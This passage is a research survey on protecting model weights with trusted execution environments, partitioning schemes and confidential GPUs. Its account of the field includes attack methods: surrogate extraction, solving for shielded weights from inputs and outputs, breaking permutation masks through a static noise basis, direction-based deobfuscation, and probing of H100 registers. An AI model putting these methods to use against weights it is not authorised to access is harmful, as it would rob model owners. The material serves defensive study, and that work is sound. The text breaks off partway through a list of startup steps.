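# Can splitting a model between secure and ordinary hardware protect large language models and frontier weights?

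## Weights, secure hardware and the three places models are deployed

A large language model consists of its weights, which are a very long list of numbers set by training, and a fairly short program that computes with them. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep the weights to itself and let customers see only the answers. But many customers want the model to run on a cloud partner's servers, in their own buildings or inside a device, where the weights sit in the memory of a machine that somebody else controls.

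Processor makers offer a partial remedy by building chips with protected areas that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read. For years these areas were too small or too slow for a language model. Researchers therefore proposed partitioning, or running a small secret part of the model inside the protected area and the rest on an ordinary accelerator such as a graphics processor (GPU). Researchers disagree about whether this protects the weights.

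### Why a copy of the weights is enough

RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, compared what a thief needs with and without a model's weights. Without them, the thief must repeat the training, which takes the data, the algorithms and thousands of GPU-years of computation. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Many engineers have to know the architecture, so one of them could memorise it and take it out, and a thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

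A competitor could then fine-tune the stolen model or sell access to it at almost no marginal cost, as *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in GPU memory, points out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though RAND counted one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. These records are too sparse to estimate how often weights are stolen, so the case for protection rests on the harm a theft would do to the owner and the public.

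The space that weights occupy follows from simple arithmetic. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight:

- 8 billion weights × 2 bytes = 16 gigabytes (GB)
- 405 billion weights × 2 bytes = 810 GB

These are the sizes of the smallest and largest models in Meta's published Llama 3.1 family. NVIDIA lists 16 GB as the minimum GPU memory for the smallest model at this precision, and 8 GB if each weight is rounded to 8 bits. The largest fits in a single server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. RAND estimates that frontier weights, those of the most capable proprietary models, reach terabytes.

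### What a trusted execution environment guarantees

The protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Companies have long encrypted data in storage and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to compute with it, and anyone who controls the operating system can read the data while it is decrypted. A TEE is meant to prevent this. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a TEE as an isolated area within the processor that shields code and data from the rest of the system while they are in use. On most server chips, the hardware also encrypts the TEE's memory.

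Attestation lets the model owner verify that the TEE is there without taking the machine holder's word for it. The owner first delivers the weights in encrypted form, so they are useless without the decryption key. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into it, then signs that fingerprint and its own identity with a key that only genuine chips hold. The owner's server releases the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of the approved software. Someone who imitates a TEE in ordinary software cannot produce the signature, so they never receive the decryption key.

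Attestation establishes which software is running, but not that the software is free of flaws. Gekker and colleagues note that the industry has no common standard for checking TEEs from different makers. The guarantee also depends on the chip withstanding attack, including by someone with physical access to it. Most research on partitioning assumes that it will.

### How much memory, and how fast

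*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts TEEs by what the hardware isolates. Intel's SGX protects an enclave, which is a region inside a single program. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which is then called a confidential virtual machine. Arm's TrustZone, the usual form on phones, divides the processor into a "normal world" for the ordinary operating system and apps and a "secure world" with a small system of its own. A confidential virtual machine is easier to use than an enclave because existing programs run in it unchanged, but the owner has to trust more software, including an entire operating system.

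*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) lists 16 to 64 megabytes (MB) of memory for TrustZone, about 128 MB for the first version of SGX and for SGX on personal computers, and gigabytes for SGX on newer servers and for confidential virtual machines. Sixteen gigabytes of weights is 250 times the top TrustZone figure. Even one of the large matrices in a single layer of Llama 3 8B, at 112 MB, would not fit in TrustZone's memory.

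The memory limit has largely gone on servers. Intel states that SGX could protect at most 256 MB before the third generation of its Xeon Scalable processors, and that from that generation on it can protect up to 512 GB per processor, or one terabyte in a two-processor machine. The 405-billion-parameter model, at 810 GB, would fit in the two-processor machine by size alone.

The effect on speed is harder to establish because published figures come from different comparisons. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, wrote that putting a whole model in a TEE slows it by up to 50 times, citing a 2018 paper on a system called Slalom. Their related figure, that a TEE computes about 30 times more slowly than a GPU, shows that most of the loss comes from moving the model from a GPU to a general-purpose processor. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*,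 measured the effect of the protection alone. They ran complete Llama 2 models on Intel server processors with and without a TEE, and on a single processor the overhead was about 5 to 6% for SGX and about 5 to 11% for TDX. In *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025), a GPU ran small language models about nine times as fast as a TDX virtual machine did. That ratio is rough, because TDX was also faster than the unprotected processor in the same tests, which suggests that the set-ups differed in more than their security. Still, it is clear enough that on a modern server the protection slows a model much less than the lack of a GPU does.

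A 70-billion-parameter model did not fit in the memory attached to one processor in Chrapek and colleagues' machine. Spreading the work over two processors raised the overhead to between 12 and 24% for TDX and as much as 230% for SGX, because the hardware has to encrypt whatever passes between the processors and the TEE software distributes data poorly between their memories. A 405-billion-parameter model may therefore fit in a two-processor SGX server but run far too slowly to be useful.

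The speed of a TEE also depends on the software running inside it. Saini and colleagues measured more than 70 milliseconds per layer to multiply by a single matrix of Llama 3 8B inside SGX, or over two seconds per token across the model's 32 layers. Chrapek and colleagues ran a whole Llama 2 model of similar size in a TEE at under 200 milliseconds per token. Saini's group used a single-threaded program and the exact integer arithmetic that masking requires, while Chrapek's group used all the cores of a larger chip and its built-in matrix unit. Any claim that TEEs are too slow for some step should therefore be judged alongside the code that was measured.

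#### Is the phone figure right?

The 16 to 64 MB for TrustZone is what phone makers usually set aside, not a hardware limit. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that TrustZone can protect only eight regions of memory, that each must be contiguous, and that contiguous memory is hard to find once a phone has been running for a while. Makers therefore reserve a small region at start-up, which is plenty for fingerprints and payment keys. *TZ-LLM* instead enlarges the secure region when the model is needed and loads later layers while the chip computes earlier ones. The group used this method to run Llama 3 8B at 8 bits per weight, about 8 GB, entirely in secure memory. Compared with an unprotected version using the same loading method, the wait for the first token was 5 to 28% longer on average, depending on the model and test, and later tokens came 1 to 5% more slowly.

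That result depended on giving the secure world access to the neural processing unit (NPU), the phone's AI accelerator, which makers normally assign to the normal world. In *FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that Llama 3.1 8B, given a 128-token prompt, needed 30.06 seconds of computation before its first token on the main processor alone and 1.94 seconds on the NPU. When the secure world reserved 8 GB of memory, a database running beside it slowed from about 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. A phone with 16 GB of memory had 8.83 GB in use straight after starting up.

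So the table's figure is right for phones as sold and wrong as a statement of what TrustZone can do. Both systems are prototypes on development boards, and both alter the operating system, which a model owner who merely publishes an app cannot do. *FlexServe* also keeps the weights in memory guarded by an extra layer of privileged software, outside TrustZone's own secure memory. With these corrections, the comparison looks like this:

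| Kind of TEE | What it isolates | Protected memory | Main obstacle for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm TrustZone, phones as sold | A separate secure world | 16–64 MB | Memory, and no access to the NPU |
| Arm TrustZone, Wang and colleagues' prototype | The same, enlarged on demand | About 8 GB | Memory taken from other apps; needs a modified operating system |
| Intel SGX, personal computers and older servers | Part of one program | 128–256 MB | Memory and speed |
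| Intel SGX, newer servers | Part of one program | Up to 512 GB per processor | Speed, above all across two processors |
| Confidential virtual machine (TDX, SEV-SNP, CCA) | A whole virtual machine | Many gigabytes | Speed, unless a protected GPU is attached |

### Who controls the machine

A model owner may place weights outside its own servers in three kinds of location, which differ in who could attack the weights and what hardware is available.

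In a partner's data centre, a cloud company owns the machines and its staff administer them. OpenAI's models run on Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic's on Amazon's, and Gekker and colleagues report that both pairs are working to bring confidential computing, the use of TEEs to protect data during processing, to these services. The potential attackers are administrators, maintenance staff, other tenants of the same cloud and outsiders who have broken in. The partner is bound by contract, can guard the building and can afford the newest processors and GPUs.

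A customer that runs a model on its own premises has both administrator access and physical access to the servers. Banks, hospitals and government bodies may want this arrangement because they cannot or do not want to send their data out. They want to keep their data secret, but the model owner wants to protect the weights, and now has to protect them from the customer. The hardware may be as good as a cloud company's, depending on what the customer buys. Li and colleagues noted in June 2024 that an NVIDIA H100, which has a confidential mode, cost about $30,000, while a consumer RTX 4090 without one cost less than $2,000.

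Models on phones, vehicles and robots are the most exposed. A car cannot wait for a distant server before it brakes, so its model has to run on board. Saini and colleagues make this point about driving and robotics in general. The owner of the device can take it apart, replace its operating system and keep attacking it for as long as they like. If every device carries the same weights, a successful attack on one is enough to steal them. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which most mobile apps left their models unprotected, and the others encrypted the file but left the decrypted weights readable in memory.

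### Exact copies, surrogates and the two yardsticks

An attacker on any of these machines may be after one of two things. An exact copy has the same weights as the original and behaves the same way on every input. The attack that Saini and colleagues built is of this kind. A surrogate model has different weights but performs about as well. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, define success at this lower grade by a margin δ: the attacker wins if

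accuracy of the surrogate ≥ accuracy of the victim − δ

on a chosen set of test questions. For a competitor who wants to sell the same service, a surrogate may be all that is needed. The definition covers only the tested task, however. A surrogate that matches a medical model on medical questions may be much worse at everything else, whereas an exact copy is not. A defence can also prevent exact copying and still let a good surrogate through.

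A surrogate's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, because an attacker can train a surrogate on a model's answers even when the whole model sits inside a TEE. Zhang and colleagues therefore place each attack between two reference points. The white-box ceiling is the case where nothing is protected, so the attacker gets the model itself with its full accuracy. The black-box baseline is the case where the whole model sits in the TEE and the attacker sees only its answers. The attacker may send a limited number of queries, fewer than 1% of the number of training examples, and may start from the public base model that was trained further to make the victim. No partitioning scheme can protect the model better than this baseline, because hiding part of a model reveals at least as much as hiding all of it.

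Their results on ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, show why both points are needed. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the baseline accuracy was 19.88% and the ceiling was 95.91%. On UTKFace (face photographs), the baseline was 45.41% and the ceiling was 90.78%. A surrogate with 50% accuracy would have covered about 40% of the distance from baseline to ceiling on CIFAR-10 but only 10% on UTKFace.

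The black-box baseline also depends on how much information the model's outputs contain. Zhang and colleagues assumed that users see only a label such as "cat", and supported this by checking 24 Android apps, all of which showed only labels. A language model returns whole passages of text, each of which gives an imitator far more to learn from. The baseline for a language model could therefore be much higher, which would make a partitioning scheme look better by comparison without making the weights any safer.

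### The question and three answers

Supporters of partitioning say a model owner can protect weights on somebody else's machine by securing only part of the computation. They argue that this works if the secure part is chosen, or the rest disguised, so well that the exposed part gives an attacker no advantage over the black-box baseline. Others would put the whole model inside a confidential virtual machine joined to a confidential GPU, which extends the same protection to the accelerator. Still others think that neither approach is strong enough for the most valuable weights, and that these should stay in guarded facilities.

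## The case for splitting a model

Designers of partitioning schemes start from the hardware that customers already own. A company that wants its model to run on phones, in cars or on office computers cannot choose the processor, and few of those machines have an accelerator with a protected mode. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model owner cannot practically modify users' hardware or ship new firmware for it. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for a TEE on the main processor and an ordinary GPU, because few GPUs with a built-in TEE were on the market.

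They then argue that a TEE on the main processor is too slow for a whole model. Many of their papers repeat the figure of 50 times slower, which mostly reflects the loss of the GPU. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports figures that separate this loss from the slowdown caused by the TEE itself. On a desktop computer, a small language model produced 17.4 tokens per second on the GPU, 2.2 on the main processor and 1.8 inside an SGX enclave. Moving from the GPU to the main processor therefore cut the speed by about seven eighths, and moving into the enclave cut the remaining speed by about a fifth. The modified TrustZone prototype by Wang and colleagues is an exception because it can use the phone's AI accelerator.

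The last part of the argument is that only some of the computation has to be secret. Li and colleagues, who designed TEESlice, compare a model to conventional software, where a program keeps its private keys in the TEE and runs everything else outside. A language model is a stack of similar layers, each of which multiplies activations (the numbers that represent the text at that point) by matrices of weights. Wang, Dong and colleagues put these multiplications at about 66% of the operations. Another 25% or so multiply activations by one another in the attention step, which relates each token to the others. Everything else, such as rescaling the activations, comes to less than 8%. If the GPU could do the multiplications without exposing anything useful about the weights, the TEE would have to do only a small share of the operations.

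Li, Xie and colleagues also explain why they rejected simpler defences. A watermark can prove who owns a stolen model but does not stop anyone from using it. Encrypting the model file does not protect it while it runs. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, is orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference. To reach their target, the black-box baseline, they wanted a model that works only while the TEE takes part in each request. Someone who copies everything outside the TEE would then get a file that does not work.

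### Shielding selected layers

The simplest schemes put some layers in the TEE and give the rest to the GPU unchanged. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on partitioning and found that before 2021 most designers cut the network at a single point. Designers decided what to protect by rules of thumb:

- DarkneTZ protects the last layers, because experiments suggested that only those reveal which examples were in the training data.
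- Serdab protects the first layers, because the data looks less like the user's input the further it travels through the network.
- Magnitude, a later scheme, makes no single cut. It protects the largest individual weights, about 1% of the total, because a model degrades badly when those are wrong.

Only Magnitude's rule concerns what the weights can do. Serdab's rule is meant to hide a user's input from a cloud server, and DarkneTZ's concerns the privacy of training data. Neither rule implies that the exposed layers are useless to someone who wants to copy the model, and later measurements by Li and colleagues showed that they are very useful.

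A single cut can also let an attacker recover the secret weights. Suppose the TEE holds one layer that multiplies its input by a secret matrix with n rows, and the attacker can see the layer's inputs and outputs. After n linearly independent inputs, the attacker can solve for every weight. Later designers therefore cut the model in many places and disguise the data that passes between the TEE and the ordinary hardware.

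The early schemes were designed for image-recognition networks, so their designers claimed little about language models. Li, Xie and colleagues adapted them for comparison. In their versions of Serdab and DarkneTZ, which put one of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers in the TEE, the TEE did about 3% of the arithmetic. With Soter, which shields a random 20% of the layers and disguises the others, it did 21%. Partitioning researchers usually assume that a TEE computes 30 times more slowly than a GPU. At that ratio, the TEE would need about six times as long for its 21% as the GPU would need for the entire model.

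#### SecureInfer

SecureInfer applies selective shielding to a language model. Nayan and colleagues chose which components to shield based on how much each would help a thief and how much computation it needs. They ran the model on a machine with an RTX 4090 and SGX, with 300 input tokens and 50 output tokens. It produced 8.44 tokens per second, 4.7 times the speed of the TEE alone and a little under half the speed of the GPU alone.

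The paper's abstract and its table of components differ on which computations run on the GPU, so it is unclear what produced this speedup. The abstract places the non-linear steps, the attention projections, the feed-forward transformations and any LoRA adapters (small add-on matrices from further training) in the enclave, and sends the other matrix multiplications to the GPU in encrypted form. The table places the non-linear activation functions on the GPU and every attention and feed-forward multiplication in the enclave. Those multiplications are nearly all of a Llama layer's arithmetic, so if the table is right, the GPU had very little to speed up and a gain of 4.7 times is hard to explain.

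The test model was also a customised Llama 2 with four layers, while the smallest published Llama 2 has 32. To test security, the group trained surrogate models on the test model's answers and reported that the defended model was much harder to imitate. But the defence included random changes to the output, and the attack used only queries. The experiment is therefore little evidence of what an attacker could learn from the parts of the model on the GPU. Nayan and colleagues also assumed an attacker with ordinary user access, which is much less than a device's owner has.

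### Training a private part on a public backbone

Li and colleagues argue that layer shielding is weak because the owner trains the whole model on private data before choosing which part to hide, and by then training has changed weights throughout the model. TEESlice reverses the order. The owner takes a public base model as the backbone, freezes its weights, attaches small private "slices" and trains only those. An attacker can already download the backbone, so running it on an unprotected GPU reveals nothing new.

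For transformers, the architecture behind language models, the slices are LoRA adapters. Where the public model multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, the new model computes

output = hW + (hA)B

with A and B as the private part. They are thin matrices: if W is 768 by 768, then A can be 768 by 4 and B 4 by 768. W has 589,824 weights, and A and B together have 6,144, or about 1% as many. The owner begins with many slices, removes those with the smallest weights and retrains. This repeats for as long as accuracy stays within 1% of what ordinary training achieves.

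When the model runs, the GPU multiplies by W while the TEE handles the slices and the non-linear steps. W is public but h must stay hidden, because an attacker who saw the numbers entering and leaving a slice could train a copy of it. The TEE therefore adds a random vector r, used only once, and works with remainders after division by a large prime p:

1. The TEE sends (h + r) mod p, which looks random.
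2. The GPU multiplies it by W and returns the result.
3. The TEE subtracts rW, which it or the model owner computed beforehand, and is left with hW.

The TEE can also check that the GPU multiplied correctly. It picks a random vector s and computes Ws in advance, then tests whether (hW)s equals h(Ws). This test takes two short vector products instead of a full matrix multiplication.

Attention is harder to offload because it multiplies two sets of activations, both of which depend on the user's input. If the TEE masks a query x and a key y with random values r and t, the product expands to

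(x + r)(y + t) = xy + xt + ry + rt

Only rt can be computed beforehand. Removing xt and ry would take the TEE about as much work as computing xy itself. Li and colleagues instead train the model to replace some attention steps with a simpler form that multiplies activations only by weights. They acknowledge that replacing all of them would noticeably harm performance. This approach has a real drawback for language models, since the owner has to change the model as well as the way it runs.

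On image networks, the TEE did on average 3.44% of the arithmetic, and surrogates were close to the black-box baseline. On a desktop with SGX and a GTX 1080, TEESlice processed 40 to 86 images per second, compared with 1 to 8 for the whole model in SGX and 84 to 495 for an unprotected GPU. The slices took 40% of the running time, data transfers 36%, the non-linear steps 21% and the GPU under 3%. Even a very small private part can therefore dominate the running time, and a faster GPU would hardly help.

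The paper's claim to protect "large language models" rests mostly on tests of Vision Transformers, which have the architecture of a language model but classify images. The versions tested have roughly 90 million and 300 million weights. The slices needed about 0.09% of the arithmetic, with almost no loss of accuracy. The one language model tested was BART, on three text-classification tasks. Surrogates averaged 55.5% accuracy against TEESlice, 56.1% against a fully shielded model and 81.5% with no protection. These are good results for these models, but sorting sentences into two classes is very different from generating text.

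*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that keeping every adapter in the TEE causes too much delay, because data has to cross between the TEE and the GPU so often. It shields only the adapters that would help a thief most and moves the others to the GPU. This again exposes some privately trained weights, so the defender has to judge which ones are safe to expose, a judgement TEESlice was meant to avoid.

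### Masking the weights

Masking schemes put all the large matrices, including the private ones, on the GPU in disguised form. Because matrix multiplication is linear, the TEE can undo certain changes to a matrix by correcting the result. In the common sequence that Saini and colleagues describe, the TEE masks the data and offloads it to the GPU, which multiplies it by the disguised weights. The TEE then restores the result the original weights would have given.

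A small example shows how this works. Let the activation be X = (1, 2) and the secret weights be

W = [[3, 1], [0, 2]]

where each inner bracket is a row. The correct result is XW = (1×3 + 2×0, 1×1 + 2×2) = (3, 5).

1. **Mask.** The owner multiplies the first column of W by 2 and the second by 4, which gives [[6, 4], [0, 8]]. Swapping the columns gives [[4, 6], [8, 0]]. The GPU receives this matrix, and the TEE keeps the two factors and the order.
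2. **Offload.** The GPU computes (1×4 + 2×8, 1×6 + 2×0) = (20, 6).
3. **Restore.** The TEE swaps the two numbers back to (6, 20) and divides by 2 and 4 to get (3, 5).

In this example, the TEE saves almost no work, doing two divisions instead of four multiplications, but the saving grows with the size of the matrix. For one token and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, as in Llama 2 7B's attention step, the GPU does 16.8 million multiplications and the TEE does 4,096 divisions.

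The example leaves X visible. Many schemes, including TEESlice, mask the activations too. *ShadowNet* (2020), an early design for image networks on phones, adds a random mask M to a layer's input and later subtracts M's effect from the output.

#### Four building blocks

A mask for W needs enough structure that the TEE can remove its effect with little computation. Zhou and colleagues explain why the obvious method, adding a random number to every entry, doesn't work. If the GPU multiplies X by W + R, the TEE has to subtract XR from the result. When R is a full matrix of random numbers, computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so the TEE saves no work by using the GPU.

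Zhou and colleagues show that seven published schemes use only four such structures between them. Permutation and scaling are the two in the example above. A sparse mask S changes only a few entries. A low-rank mask changes every entry, but it is the product of two thin matrices, A and Bᵀ (B with its rows and columns swapped), so the TEE can work with those instead.

Both kinds of additive mask work on the same small matrix W. If the mask adds 5 to the top right entry, the GPU returns (3, 10), and the TEE subtracts (0, 5) to recover (3, 5). A low-rank mask could be the column (1, 2) times the row (1, 3), which is [[1, 3], [2, 6]]. Adding it to W gives [[4, 4], [2, 8]], and the GPU multiplies X by this matrix and returns (8, 20). The TEE multiplies X by the column to get 5, multiplies that by the row to get (5, 15), and subtracts the result to recover (3, 5).

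The table shows how much computation the TEE does for m tokens and an n by n matrix, where the full multiplication takes mn² steps. The last column gives the number of multiplications and divisions the TEE does for one token at n = 4,096, where the full multiplication takes 16.8 million steps.

| Building block | Matrix sent to the GPU | How the TEE restores XW from the GPU's result Y | TEE cost | Example | Scheme |
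|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation Π | WΠ | YΠ⁻¹ | Copying only | 0 | TransLinkGuard |
| Scaling D | WD | YD⁻¹ | mn | 4,096 | Soter, TSQP |
| Sparse mask S | W + S | Y − XS | m × number of masked entries | About 168,000 if 1% are masked | Magnitude |
| Low-rank mask ABᵀ | W + ABᵀ | Y − (XA)Bᵀ | About 2mnr for rank r | About 16,000 at rank 2 | LoRO |
| Low-rank mask L, scaling and permutation | (W + L)DΠ | YΠ⁻¹D⁻¹ − XL | A small multiple of mn | About 12,000 | ArrowCloak |

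Designers can combine the blocks, and the costs simply add up. But Zhou and colleagues prove that any affordable combination, however long, reduces to the single form

(W + S + L)DΠ

Two permutations in a row are equivalent to a single permutation, and the same is true of scalings. The sum of two low-rank masks is also a low-rank mask. Repeating these methods therefore never produces a new kind of disguise.

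Some designers have tried heavier transformations. GroupCover mixes whole columns within k groups, but the TEE then has to do roughly 1/k of the original multiplication, so Wang, Dong and colleagues do not count GroupCover among the lightweight schemes.

#### Soter, TSQP and LoRO

Soter uses the simplest scaling. It multiplies a layer's whole matrix by one secret number, which it changes periodically, and the TEE divides the layer's output by that number. TSQP is built for models whose weights have been rounded to save space. These models store small integers and a scale factor that turns them back into weights, and TSQP keeps the scale factor in the TEE.

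*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme designed to disguise every weight in a language model without the overhead of a full random mask. The scheme generates masks from thin matrices and reuses a few of these across all layers, since separate masks for a 7-billion-parameter model could take several gigabytes of secure memory. Xiong and colleagues reported a stealing accuracy of 0.94, apparently as a multiple of the black-box baseline, compared with at least 3.37 for earlier methods. Latency was 1.49 times that of normal inference, compared with 112 times for running the whole model in a TEE. They also reported no loss of accuracy and no need for retraining, which would make LoRO much easier to adopt than TEESlice.

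The limited space inside a TEE shapes all these designs. The more recent *MirageNet* (2026) treats minimizing the data kept in the TEE as a central problem. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues argue that existing schemes with security guarantees lose too much time in exchanges with the TEE, and that the fast ones are insecure. They present their own design as a way to avoid both problems.

#### How TransLinkGuard locks a language model

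TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights of every layer in a secret order. A shuffled layer works only if its input arrives in the matching order, and only the TEE knows how to arrange that. In symbols, if π is the permutation and πᵀ its reverse, then

(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

so the shuffles cancel for an authorised input and produce nonsense for any other. Each layer then works as follows:

1. The GPU runs the attention step on the shuffled input. The result comes out in the same shuffled order.
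2. The GPU multiplies by the first feed-forward matrix, which cancels the shuffle and leaves an ordinary activation a.
3. The TEE adds a random vector m to a and shuffles the sum.
4. The GPU multiplies by the second feed-forward matrix V, whose rows are in the matching order, and returns aV + mV.
5. The TEE subtracts mV and puts the result in the order that the next layer expects.

The random vector stops an observer from working out the secret order by comparing what enters and leaves the TEE. Li, Xie and colleagues point out that an attacker guessing the order for a layer 4,096 wide would have one chance in 4,096 factorial. These odds rule out guessing, but not every other way to find the order.

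They tested the scheme on RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2, ChatGLM-6B and Llama 2 7B. Judging by the arithmetic they need, the versions of the first three have a little over 100 million weights each. The attacker had about 1% of the training data. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, the unprotected Llama model scored 42.68%, a surrogate stolen from the protected model scored 0.47%, and the black-box baseline scored 1.04%. Averaged over all models and tasks, surrogates scored 1.01 times the baseline, compared with 2.50 times for no protection. Individual results varied widely. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the GPT-2 surrogate scored 47.8% against a baseline of 35.2%, while the RoBERTa surrogate scored nearly nine points below its own baseline.

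The group also simulated an attacker who understood the design and retrained the part of each layer that depends on the TEE. This raised the Llama surrogate's GSM8k score to 5.29%, still far below the original model's. Of the claims covered here, these have the best support for language models, because the tests included billion-parameter models and tasks that require written answers.

The claims about speed have less evidence to support them. TransLinkGuard's TEE performs 0.0115% of Llama 2 7B's arithmetic, but Li, Xie and colleagues counted operations and did not time the system on real hardware. Data has to enter the TEE twice in every layer, or 64 times per token in a 32-layer model. Transfers took more than a third of TEESlice's running time, so they could slow TransLinkGuard considerably too.

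The count also leaves out mV. Li, Xie and colleagues say that the TEE can compute it in idle time or the owner can supply it, as in TEESlice. Either way, every fresh m still requires a full multiplication by V. Saini and colleagues describe the usual shortcut, a static noise basis. At start-up, the TEE prepares a small fixed set of random vectors and their products with V. For each mask, it mixes the vectors in new proportions, then mixes the stored products in the same proportions to get mV. These masks take little computation, but they are no longer independent of one another, and Saini's group used that dependence to recover the secret order.

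### ArrowCloak and the claim of mathematical hardness

In the worked example, the second column of the disguised matrix [[4, 6], [8, 0]] is (6, 0), which is the original column (3, 0) doubled. If each column is drawn as an arrow, scaling changes its length and permutation changes its place in the matrix, but neither changes its direction. Wang, Dong and colleagues found that an attacker with the public base model can use these directions to undo the scaling and permutation, and they designed ArrowCloak to hide the directions.

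In the notation of Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, the construction has three steps:

1. Choose secret numbers k₁ to kₙ and add up the columns of W in those proportions: v = k₁w₁ + … + kₙwₙ.
2. Replace each column wᵢ with pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv, where pᵢ and qᵢ are also secret. Adding a multiple of v turns the arrow.
3. Shuffle the columns.

If D is the scaling by the numbers pᵢ, and q is the column of the numbers qᵢ, the GPU receives

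W_obf = (WD + vqᵀ)Π

and the TEE restores the result from the GPU's output Y with

XW = YΠ⁻¹D⁻¹ − (Xv)qᵀD⁻¹

On the small matrix, let k = (1, 1), so that v is (3, 0) + (1, 2) = (4, 2). With p = (2, 4) and q = (1, 3), the columns become (10, 2) and (16, 14), and both point in new directions. After the swap, the GPU computes (44, 14). The TEE reorders this to (14, 44) and computes Xv = 8. It subtracts 8 times q to get (6, 20), then divides by 2 and 4 to get (3, 5). ArrowCloak takes little more computation than scaling because it adds only the product Xv and its multiples.

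Most designers of masking schemes had argued for security by showing that certain attacks failed. Wang, Dong and colleagues wanted a stronger argument and turned to Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers use as a foundation for encryption. Someone picks a secret s and publishes a random matrix A together with

b = As + e (mod u)

where e is a list of small random errors and u is a fixed whole number. Without the errors, anyone could find s by ordinary algebra. With them, cryptographers believe that finding s is infeasible for suitable choices of size and error.

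To connect this to ArrowCloak, write H for the whole secret transformation, so that W_obf = WH. Then

W_pre = W_obf H⁻¹ + (W_pre − W)

where W_pre holds the weights of the public base model. The equation has the same shape as Learning with Errors. The public weights stand in for b, the disguised weights for A and the inverse of the secret transformation for s. The small changes made by private training play the part of the errors. Wang, Dong and colleagues rounded the numbers to integers, checked that the changes were distributed like suitable errors, and concluded that recovering the weights is as hard as solving Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues reject this conclusion and have broken the scheme.

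Wang, Dong and colleagues tested ArrowCloak on four models from the BERT, GPT-2 and Vision Transformer families, using seven datasets. Their own direction-based attack did only about 10% better against ArrowCloak than against a fully shielded model. On a machine with SGX, inference was 2.83 times faster than with the whole model in the enclave. This gain is modest, given that Nayan and colleagues' unprotected GPU ran almost ten times as fast as their enclave. The models tested with ArrowCloak were also small. Wang, Dong and colleagues give 768 and 1,024 as typical matrix widths, compared with 4,096 in Llama 2 7B.

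## The case for keeping the whole model in confidential GPUs

Designers of partitioning schemes assume that the secure hardware cannot include the GPU. This was true of commercial GPUs until the H100, which NVIDIA describes as the first GPU to support confidential computing. On such a GPU, the whole model can run in protected memory while the machine's administrator sees only encrypted data. On this view, partitioning was a workaround for the lack of secure GPUs and is no longer needed, at least on servers. Chrapek and colleagues point out that the designers of most earlier systems cited low TEE performance as the reason for moving only part of a model into a TEE, and that this made the systems less secure.

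Besides speed, keeping the whole model in confidential GPUs simplifies the security argument. The owner of a partitioned model has to show that everything the unprotected GPU handles is useless to a thief. When the whole model is inside the protected area, an attacker gets only ciphertext and the model's answers, which is the black-box baseline by definition. The owner also doesn't have to retrain the model or change its architecture, and the protection doesn't depend on whether the model was derived from a public one.

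Keeping the whole model in a confidential GPU requires trusting more components than partitioning does. Partitioning already depends on the processor's TEE, and a confidential GPU adds NVIDIA's chip, firmware and driver. If one of these fails, an attacker gets the unobfuscated weights.

### How a GPU joins the protected area

NVIDIA's design needs a server processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, using Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The processor stops attached devices from reading the virtual machine's memory, since a device might be malicious, and this normally blocks the GPU too. NVIDIA has published few details of how it solves this problem. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study from IBM and Ohio State University, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the solution by recording what passed between NVIDIA's driver and an H100.

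The H100 divides its memory into a large protected region and a small unprotected one. The weights sit unencrypted in the protected region because the GPU has to compute with them. A hardware firewall blocks the host machine from that region and from most of the control registers that administrators normally use to inspect the GPU. Gu's group tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million register addresses from the host. About 8% returned a nonzero value in normal mode, but only 1,042 (0.02%) did in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what all 1,042 are for.

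Data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU through a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory that both can reach. The driver in the virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in the buffer. The GPU copies it, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it inside the protected region. An administrator can read the buffer but sees only ciphertext.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

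As with any TEE, the owner delivers encrypted weights and releases the key only after attestation, but now the GPU has to attest as well. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the hardware starts up, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* adds the release of the key. Put together, the sequence is:

1. **Reset.** The machine's operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU's firmware wipes its memory and sets up the firewall.
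2. **Start.** The processor starts the confidential virtual machine, takes a fingerprint of its software and assigns the GPU to it.
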